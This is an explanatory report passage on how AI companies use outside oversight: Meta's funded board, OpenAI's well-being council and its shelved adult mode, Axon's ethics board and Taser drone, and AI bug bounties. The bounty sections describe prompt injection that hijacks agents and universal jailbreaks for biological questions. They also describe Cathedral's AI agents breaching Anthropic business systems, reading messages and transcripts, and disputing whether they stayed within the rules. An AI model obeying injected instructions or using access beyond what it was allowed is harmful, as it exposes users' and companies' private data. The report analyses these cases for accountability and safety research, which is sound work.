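| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

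Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a factory looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

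In the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution when the central fund was paying, which rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The new system did not end false reporting, though. For particles in smoke, 39% of readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

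About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the usual system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the usual system, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the law hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

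The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much central payment achieves alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays.

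Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What an expert board could copy

Like the central fund in Gujarat, Meta's trust pays members a set fee that does not depend on their findings. But Meta finances the trust and can let it run out of money, while the factories in Gujarat could not end the fund because the researchers had raised the money for it.

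*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) puts this kind of independence on a scale. At the bottom are companies that review themselves. Higher up are outside organisations that the audited company pays, which is how most algorithm audits work today. At the top are auditors who are appointed and paid by somebody else and have an enforceable right to information. Meta's board falls between the last two. Trustees appoint its members and a trust pays them, but Meta chose the trustees, supplies the money and can decline requests for information.

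Meta's board assigns members to most panels at random, which stops anyone from picking a friendly panel for a case. But Meta always deals with the same board, which always has the same funder. Several companies that shared a board could easily copy the random assignment. If 20 retailers shared a pool of 30 experts, a coordinator could draw three names at random for each case, and no expert would depend on one retailer for their income.

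Repeat checks are harder for judgements about free speech than for pollution readings, because those judgements have no true value to compare against. Two careful panels may disagree about a post, and a bonus for agreeing with the other panel would mainly reward members for guessing the majority view. An outside laboratory can still check facts. For example, it can ask the retailer's chatbot about cleaning baths and count the dangerous answers. It could also check a random fifth of the recommendations that a company calls complete to see whether anything has changed, which would have caught the missing survey of researchers at Meta.

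If the laboratory uses an AI model to grade the answers, that model should come from a different family than the chatbot's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that two systems built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, and that models tend to prefer text they would have written.

Other safeguards come from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between the auditor and that company. It defines a client's payments as "material" when people could reasonably see them as a threat to the auditor's independence. Meta's payments to its board clearly meet that definition. These safeguards cost little and a board should have them, but Gujarat also had sensible written rules, and they did not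 make up for letting the factory choose and pay its auditor.

The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. An expert board can back its recommendations only with publicity, so more honest findings may change a deployer's behaviour less than they changed the worst polluters' behaviour.

### Who should pay

The main argument for company funding is that it is already available. A company can set up a board without waiting for a law, and can agree by contract to open records that outsiders could not otherwise see. The business that creates the risk also pays for the board. Meta has supported its board for seven years, including after public criticism, and Carozza notes that other companies have not yet accepted such scrutiny. If the alternative is no board, a board with an imperfect trust is better.

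The argument against this arrangement is that one company can end it. If 20 companies pooled funding and each supplied 5% of the budget, a board that angered one of them would lose only 5% of its money. But in a voluntary pool, the company with the worst record has the most reason to leave, and the members may together prefer a lenient board. Gujarat's factories could not opt out, because the law required an audit and the regulator assigned their auditors.

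Public funding removes the companies' control over the budget but gives politicians control instead. This is a serious problem for a body like Meta's, which decides whether posts that criticise governments stay online. It matters less for a board that checks whether a chatbot gives cleaning advice that could poison someone, because officials have little reason to want a particular answer. A compulsory fee on deployers, collected and spent by an independent office, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would require a law, and AI laws have so far mostly dealt with developers of the largest models.

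Until then, a company that wants a credible board can at least make the board's funding hard to cut off quickly. It could pay three years ahead and add another year's money every January, so that a decision to stop would take effect only three years later. It should let an outside body, such as a consumer group or a university, choose the trustees. A retailer with 500 employees cannot afford a $30 million board, but it could join a pool run by its trade association. Each member's fee would depend on its number of chatbot users, and members would have to give long notice before leaving. The retailers would have to agree on the fee before the first case, while none of them knows whose chatbot it will be about.

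## Expert councils that can only advise: OpenAI and Axon

A company can also consult outside experts without promising to follow their advice. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a council on mental health. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and is the main American supplier of police body cameras, did it in 2018 with a board on the ethics of AI in policing. Each group later opposed a product that its company wanted. Both companies continued with their plans at first, then paused them, only partly because of the experts' opposition.

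### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced the eight-member council on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it choose which controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

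Most members study how technology affects mental health, and several specialise in children. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six members, and none of their biographies mentions suicide prevention. This is a serious omission for a company whose users have included people in crisis, although OpenAI also consults a separate network of doctors, some of whom work on crisis intervention. It is unclear why two names are missing from the page, whether OpenAI pays the members, how long they serve, or whether they may publish their advice.

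Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that verified adults could soon have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The post surprised OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world".

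OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

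The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which supports the argument about minors. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the software would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would look for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It is unclear whether the council knew the 12% figure in January.

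### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI had planned to release adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users but would still release adult mode. The Journal then revealed the council's opposition. By 26 March OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. On 6 September adult mode still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

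The research OpenAI says it wants is about the danger the council raised first, which is some evidence that the members had an effect. But OpenAI heard their objections in January and kept working on the feature for about two more months, and it had other reasons to stop:

- **Employees** warned about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that take the place of real relationships. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI fired a policy executive who had criticised the plan, after a colleague accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.
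- **Engineers** had trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex.
- **Investors** also had concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* cites a Financial Times report that links the indefinite hold to investors and employees.
- **Other products** were being cut too. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* points out that OpenAI had begun closing Sora, its video maker, only days earlier.

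A company can also reach the same decision without a public fight. In October 2025, within days of Altman's post, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, ruled out erotic chatbots (Fortune, 2025).

The council probably strengthened the case of people inside OpenAI who already disliked the plan, but there is no sign that its January objections alone stopped the launch. Its influence is easier to see on features the company wanted anyway. Besides the parental controls, OpenAI credits the council, along with its network of doctors and outside organisations, with informing Trusted Contact, which can notify someone close to a user in a serious safety situation.

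### How Axon's board worked

Much more is known about Axon's board because it published its rules and pay. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon covered their travel and paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings held annually. The total was $15,000 a year per member, or $165,000 for all 11 if everyone accepted. Some members gave the meeting fee to charity or turned it down. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that prepared the meetings and helped write the report.

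Members signed limited confidentiality agreements that barred them from discussing a product until Axon made it public. If Axon dropped a product, the information stayed secret. The company's commitments to the board included discussing ethically risky products with it before launch and explaining what data had trained an algorithm. Employees with concerns could go to a board member or to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command. This gave the board a way to hear about problems that executives had left out of their presentations.

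Axon's board had critics from the start. Axon chose the first members. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited turned it down, some partly because of the confidentiality agreements. In April 2018, more than 40 organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, wrote to the board. They argued that a process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities, and that Axon should never offer live face recognition on body cameras.

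The board's first report partly agreed with them. It concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products given the state of the technology. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, Axon disconnected a feature of Axon Citizen, its service for sending evidence to the police, after the board raised concerns that included fake videos and the anonymity of people reporting police misconduct.

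The board attributed much of this to timing. Advice given before engineers start work can change a design easily, whereas a company that has already built the product has to discard work to change it. But in one case members learned of a product only shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it, and Axon's presentations took up much of the first meetings. Axon then began sending videos and briefings in advance so that members could use the meetings to ask questions.

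### The Taser drone

For more than a year, the board studied Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a limited trial in which police would use the drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial.

The members who later resigned explained the vote in Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. They took seriously the chance that the drone would save lives. But police had already misused ordinary Tasers, including on children and people under restraint, and officers might use force more often if they could use it from a distance. Axon was willing to accept safeguards such as a ban on autonomous firing and required approval by lawmakers, but the majority still thought a trial would be irresponsible because some police departments do not enforce their own rules. Since Axon was free to ignore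 the vote, the board had also worked out which controls any trial would need.

Then, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much wider plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered this use. It had two days' notice of the announcement, according to a Protocol article quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith defended the announcement as part of a public conversation about school safety.

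Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time it had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the Taser drone trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it and resigned because of how Axon had treated the board.

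Smith said Axon was "pausing work on this project" to consult more widely, Futurism reported. He was under pressure from both the resignations and objections on social media. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director had sat on the board, thanked the people who had objected there.

### What came after the resignations

The pause did not end the project. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, though the idea was at an early stage. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The former members criticised the company, but because they had resigned, they no longer saw its plans.

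In September 2022 Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. Some of its members have been in prison or have lost family to violence, which partly answers the complaint civil rights groups made in 2018. But The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, that its operating principles were not on Axon's website, and that the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising it on armed drones. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The council published a report for 2023, and Axon expanded the next one into a general report on responsible innovation.

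The board's best-known success has also proved temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. About 50 officers took part, and staff checked the matches later at the station. Smith called the test early-stage field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. The board's objection in 2019 was partly about accuracy, so the test does not necessarily break a promise. But the board had also wanted public debate before any police force adopted the technology, and Friedman said the company and the police were going ahead without it. Axon admitted that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make the system less accurate for people with darker skin.

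### Where an advisory council gets its influence

If an advisory council sees a plan early, it can persuade the company while the plan is still easy to change. Later, the company may still back down to avoid a public disagreement with experts whose names it has used to reassure people. As a last resort, members can threaten to resign.

| Decision | Early access | Pressure from a public split | Resignation |
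|---|---|---|---|
| Axon: face recognition, 2019 | Yes, before Axon had a product | Yes, the board published its advice and asked for a public reply | Not needed |
| Axon: Taser drones in schools, 2022 | No, two days' notice | Not enough to stop the announcement | Nine left, and Axon paused |
| OpenAI: parental controls, 2025 | Yes, during development | No known disagreement | Not needed |
| OpenAI: adult mode, 2026 | No, Altman had announced it three months before the briefing | Only after the press revealed the dispute | No known resignation in protest |

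Both companies listened most when they involved the experts early, but the products may explain this as much as the timing does. OpenAI already wanted to release parental controls, and Axon had nobody working on a face-matching product when it gave up the idea. If OpenAI had asked its council about erotica early, the same argument might have happened sooner.

A company has less reason to fear disagreeing with its experts if it expects that they can't or won't speak publicly. Axon's board had published before and was writing a report on the drone trial when Smith made his announcement. OpenAI's council has no known right to publish, and the public learned of its objections only from the Journal.

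Resignation is the strongest of these threats, but a group can carry it out only once. By resigning, the Axon members lost their access to unreleased products and gained a pause that proved short. They may still have been right to leave, since staying would have made them appear to support a plan they considered dangerous. But the threat is more useful before anyone carries it out, and a council that makes it over every disagreement will soon be ignored or have to resign.

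Pay also affects how easily members can resign. A professor with a salary can give up $15,000 a year much more easily than $150,000. A modest fee therefore helps keep advisory council members free to leave. It would not work the same way for Meta's board, whose members hear cases regularly and need to be paid for far more of their time.

### What a council's charter should contain

If the home-goods retailer wants five outside experts to advise it on its chatbot, most of the failures at OpenAI and Axon suggest something to include in the council's written rules.

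The charter should list the decisions that must go to the council. For the retailer, these could include letting the chatbot advise on a new kind of dangerous product, letting children use it, or removing a safety restriction. A major change to a plan should count as a new decision, so that advice on a small trial does not cover a national launch. The retailer should also have to consult the council again before going against advice it had accepted. This rule would have applied to Axon's return to face recognition.

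Deadlines matter as much as the list. Axon promised to consult its board when considering a risky product and before launching it, but its principles set no number of days. The retailer could promise to give the council the full plan 60 days before a launch or a public announcement, whichever comes first. The deadline should cover announcements because a chief executive will find it embarrassing to withdraw a public promise. Emergencies need an exception so that staff can block advice like the bleach mixture at once and inform the council afterwards.

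When the retailer rejects advice, a named executive should reply in writing within 30 days, explaining which facts or arguments the company disputes and what evidence would change its decision. "We have considered your concerns" would not be enough. For adult mode, OpenAI would have had to state what rate of age-check errors it could accept and how it planned to detect emotional dependence. Such a reply would also give the council specific statements to check a year later.

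The council should have the right to publish its advice, any dissent and the company's reply without asking permission. Axon's confidentiality rule is a reasonable start, but it let members speak only once a product was public. For a plan that could seriously hurt people, the charter could allow a short public objection before launch. The company would first have two weeks to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion. An outside organisation should keep copies of what the council publishes, as the Policing Project did with the reports that disappeared from Axon's website.

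The retailer could copy the Meta board's fixed three-year terms and its limits on removing members. It should also stagger the terms so that it cannot replace everyone at once, and announce each departure and the reason for it. The council should choose its own chair from its outside members. The company should give six months' notice before closing the council and let the council publish a final report.

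Pay should be a published annual sum that doesn't depend on the advice or on the number of meetings. Two-thirds of an Axon member's pay came from meetings, so a company with similar rules could save money by holding fewer. Five members at $15,000 each would cost the retailer $75,000 a year, plus somebody's time to prepare the papers.

The council also needs information that executives have not selected. The retailer could send it a summary of harm reports every three months, let it read a random sample of complaints with names removed, and give employees a private way to contact one member. Otherwise the council can judge only the problems managers choose to bring to it and will be of little use for finding harm early.

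OpenAI has worked out terms of this kind for other outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out protocols for four organisations that assess its models from inside the company. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors do a different job from the well-being council, but the same topics would suit a council's charter.

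### The case for leaving the decision with the company

OpenAI keeps the final decision because it is accountable for the result. If adult mode harms someone, the victim can sue OpenAI, and its managers have to answer to investors and regulators. A psychologist who attends a few meetings a year bears little of that risk. A binding vote could even let managers shift blame to the experts who approved the product.

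Part-time advisers also know less about the product than the people who build it. Axon's board admitted that it had neither the time nor the expertise to examine everything the company sold, and that its membership was not as diverse as it should be. Experts also disagree with each other. Four of the 12 members supported the drone trial, and it is not obvious that the majority of a board the company originally helped choose should decide what the police may buy.

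Withholding these products has downsides too. Axon estimated that officers could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it analysed, though it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked. Even if the true figure is far lower, withholding the drone could lead to more deaths. Withholding adult mode denies adults a legal product because it might harm some of them or some teenagers.

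These are good arguments against giving a council a general veto, but they do not justify giving it two days' notice, letting nobody outside the company read its advice, or leaving the decision to the company alone. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop, because a company can always put profit ahead of non-binding advice.

A deployer could keep the final decision and still give its council the power to delay. For example, a two-thirds vote could postpone a launch or announcement by 30 days while the company prepared its written reply. The eight of 12 members who opposed Axon's trial would have just met that threshold, so they could have held back the school plan until July. Smith could still have announced it then, but he would have had the board's reasons, and more than a month would have passed since the shooting.

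## OpenAI's bounties for security and safety flaws

Researchers in a bug bounty test the product themselves, whereas Axon's advisers mostly saw what the company chose to show them. OpenAI opened its first bounty, for security flaws, in April 2023. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that participants found 14 flaws within 24 hours and earned an average of $1,287.50 for each. OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, and it also runs a closed one on biological risk. None of the three bounties clearly covers cases where a chatbot gives an ordinary customer dangerous advice.

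### From scope to payment

Suppose a researcher suspects that she can read other people's ChatGPT conversations. She first checks the scope, which lists the products she may test and the flaws OpenAI will pay for. She then signs up with Bugcrowd, a company that handles bounty reports for its clients. (Anthropic uses a competitor, HackerOne.)

A 2024 version of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd lets researchers test only with their own accounts and forbids them to disrupt the service or destroy data. If they reach somebody else's data, they must stop, report the flaw immediately and delete their copies. One stranger's conversation is enough to prove the flaw, and reading more would only add to the harm.

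A researcher's report needs a proof of concept, a working demonstration that staff can repeat. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic pays nothing if staff can't reproduce the flaw from the report, and staff can close unverified reports written by a scanner or an AI model. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty.

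OpenAI then rates the flaw's severity. It starts from Bugcrowd's public taxonomy, which assigns priorities to common types of flaw. The lowest level, "informational", earns no reward. OpenAI can change the rating based on how likely the flaw is to cause damage and how much damage it could cause, but promises a detailed explanation if it lowers the rating. The reward depends on the final rating.

After that, engineers fix the flaw. The researcher has to keep the details secret until OpenAI allows her to publish, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. If OpenAI misses that target, the rules still don't allow her to publish. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline of its own, though it refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

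The researcher bears most of the financial risk. She may work for weeks and then learn that someone else reported the flaw the day before.

### What the two public programmes accept

| | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest reward** | $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product; $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 |
| **Accepts** | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and services, including ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the programming interface | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways round account bans and limits on automation |
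| **Excludes** | What a model says, unless it has a security effect that staff can verify; invented answers; code that runs inside ChatGPT's isolated environment as intended | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by browsing websites or sending emails.

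OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The $100,000 maximum dates from an earlier increase, from $20,000, reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The new bonuses reward well-documented reports and researchers who contribute repeatedly, and OpenAI also set aside money for short campaigns on new features. It promised to pay the difference to anyone who had received a smaller bounty in the previous 30 days, so researchers did not lose money by reporting promptly.

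The safety bounty mainly covers agents. OpenAI (2026) gives the example of an attacker's text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or reveal private information. This is prompt injection, the same kind of attack as the planted review on the home-goods retailer's website. The safety and security teams sort the reports together and can move them between the two programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong form doesn't have to start again.

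To qualify, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. This rule keeps out flukes, but a less reliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If 10,000 agents read a web page whose text hijacks one in ten of them, the attacker controls 1,000 agents. The success rate is also hard to measure. If an attack works in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher should make.

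*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% rule far too demanding. It also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts attacks that work only some of the time if the result is serious and the researcher can show it was not a one-off. The two rules are hard to reconcile for hijacked agents, so a researcher whose attack works less than half the time would do well to ask OpenAI which rule applies before putting much work into it.

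### Why most bad answers earn nothing

OpenAI explains in its 2024 security rules that problems with what a model says are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. If a program shows one customer's invoice to another, an engineer can correct the permission check and test that it works. If a chatbot can be talked into being rude, thousands of different wordings may work, and blocking one leaves the rest. A company that paid for each one would have to decide whether the hundredth was a new flaw or a duplicate of the first. Many such answers are also harmless, like OpenAI's examples of rude language and information that anyone can find with a search engine.

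These are good reasons not to pay for every screenshot of an embarrassing answer, but they are weaker when the answer could hurt someone. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that OpenAI should at least pay for reports of dangerous information. OpenAI leaves some room for this, since it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have specific steps to fix them.

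Suppose ChatGPT told someone to clean a bath with bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, which produce toxic gas when mixed. The advice could lead directly to harm, but no attacker is involved, and the mistake might appear in one answer out of 50. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the $7,500 maximum is for severe, consistently reproducible problems whose finders also recommend a remedy. A safety researcher might meet those requirements, but the person who breathed the gas would almost certainly have to use the ordinary, unpaid feedback form.

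### What the price gap means

OpenAI's top award for a security flaw, before bonuses, is 13 times its top award for a safety flaw. But its biological bounty programme pays $50,000 for a way round ChatGPT's safeguards, more than the $30,000 limit for most critical security flaws. The lower top award for safety flaws may therefore not mean that OpenAI cares less about them.

Differences in how easily flaws can be rated probably explain more of the gap. For biological risk, OpenAI has a fixed set of questions, and graders can check whether a researcher got answers to all of them. Security teams have decades of experience rating flaws by what an attacker could reach. Nobody has an equally accepted way to rate an agent that sometimes misleads its user, so a company that offered $100,000 for the worst case would face many arguments about which case was worst.

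Competition from other buyers may also affect how much companies pay for flaws. Criminals and governments buy security flaws, so a company that pays too little risks the finder selling to someone who will use the flaw. Hardly anyone would buy proof that a chatbot gives bad cleaning advice. The market price of a flaw is therefore a poor measure of how many people it could hurt.

The difference in rewards gives researchers who are equally good at finding security and safety flaws a strong reason to choose security. At the time of the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly in March 2026, so outsiders may have had only a few months to take part. The author thinks the most likely explanation for the few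 rewards and low payments is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Too little publicity or a narrow reading of the rules would produce the same numbers, and OpenAI doesn't publish a list of accepted and rejected reports that would show which explanation is right.

Google rewards reports of both kinds of flaw through one programme. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, announced that Google's existing bounty would cover attacks on generative AI. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme now pays up to $20,000, depending on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. The highest category includes prompt injections that make an AI system take a harmful action, such as when an agent obeys instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. A researcher who hijacks an agent in one of Google's most important products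 could earn more than twice the maximum OpenAI's safety bounty allows. Google also pays for theft of a model's parameters and for attacks that leak a user's private data. Like OpenAI, it doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. It also doesn't pay for invented answers.

### Closed bounties for biological risk

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve biological weapons. Both want universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions instead of one.

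| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | One prompt must get answers to all five of the company's biological safety questions | A new technique must get detailed answers to the company's set of harmful biological questions |
| **Reward** | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Up to $35,000 per technique, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are |
| **Who can enter** | People the company invites, and applicants it accepts | Applicants the company accepts |
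| **What stays secret** | All prompts, answers, findings and communications | Almost everything except that the programme exists and that the person takes part |

OpenAI's entry and confidentiality terms come from its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026 with a reward of $25,000 for the first person to succeed. OpenAI doubled the reward when it added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July. Applicants need experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward, from $15,000 in 2024, when its test included other weapons and cyberattacks, to $25,000 in 2025.

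Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most bounties, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon before the company has blocked it. But Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to get the company's consent before disclosing even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed. Outsiders therefore can't check how quickly the company acted or how many people succeeded.

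The agreement may also slow repairs at other companies whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty explicitly allows people to report similar flaws to other companies. Its biological bounty has no such exception, so a participant who suspects that her technique also works on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's permission to share it. A standing agreement between the companies to share these findings with each other would fix this without making them public.

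### Twitter's bounty for bias

In 2021 Twitter paid for evidence of bias in its photo-cropping model, a kind of harm that most AI bounties exclude. The model chose which part of a large photo to show in the preview by predicting where people would look first. In 2020 users had noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own tests, published in May 2021, showed a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. By then Twitter had stopped the automatic cropping on phones.

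That summer the company published the model's code and gave contestants about a week to show what harm the model could do. Judges at DEF CON, a hacker conference, gave each entry points for the type of harm, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out of pictures. They adjusted the points for how severe the harm was, how many people it affected and how likely it was. For deliberate attacks, they considered how easy the attack was to carry out instead of how likely the harm was. Clear reasoning and originality also counted.

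Twitter's 2021 contest to find bias in its image-cropping model awarded $7,000 in prizes. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see which changes raised the model's prediction of how eye-catching they were. The model rated faces higher when they looked slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other entries showed that it tended to crop out older and disabled people, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic and lighter-skinned emoji over darker ones.

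Twitter paid $7,000 for several findings that its own tests on race and gender had not covered. But it made the work easy by letting contestants run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, which nobody can do with ChatGPT. Twitter had also already dropped the model from its phone apps, so bad news did it little harm. The contest doesn't show whether a company would be as open to evidence against a product it depended on. Twitter also held the contest only once. Rumman Chowdhury, the researcher who later warned that FLARE-AI could be flooded with trivial reports, led the team behind it, and Twitter's new management dismissed the team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

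### Safe harbour and the Cathedral dispute

A researcher who breaks into a company's systems to report a flaw may be breaking the same laws as a criminal hacker. HackerOne calls many anti-hacking laws outdated and too broad, and advises every company that invites testing to offer a safe harbour. It also says the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw the protection later because of a disagreement.

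Anthropic's policy does not meet the first of these standards. The company promises not to sue researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but whether they have made that effort is its "sole determination". In October 2026, Anthropic and a group of researchers disagreed publicly about whether the researchers had made such an effort.

The researchers worked for Cathedral, a security company founded months earlier by four former employees of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's account that its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral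 said it had accessed as little data as possible, and argued that ordinary office software could expose even the most advanced companies.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. A spokesperson said in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside products. The 12-hour figure could still be right if it counts only the agents' time on the route that worked.

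The argument about the rules is more important for other researchers. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, says that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Three of Anthropic's published rules bear on this:

- Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to in order to prove it, and must avoid reading communications unless they come across them by accident. Slack messages and meeting transcripts are communications, so much depends on how many Cathedral's agents opened and whether they needed to.
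- Researchers must get written confirmation before they tell a third party about a flaw. The Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and officials passed it around the US government. It is unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to either.
- Anthropic's disclosure policy, in a version from February 2025, excludes systems that belong to its suppliers and tells researchers to follow the suppliers' own rules. If that exclusion still applied in October 2026, the route Cathedral used was outside the policy.

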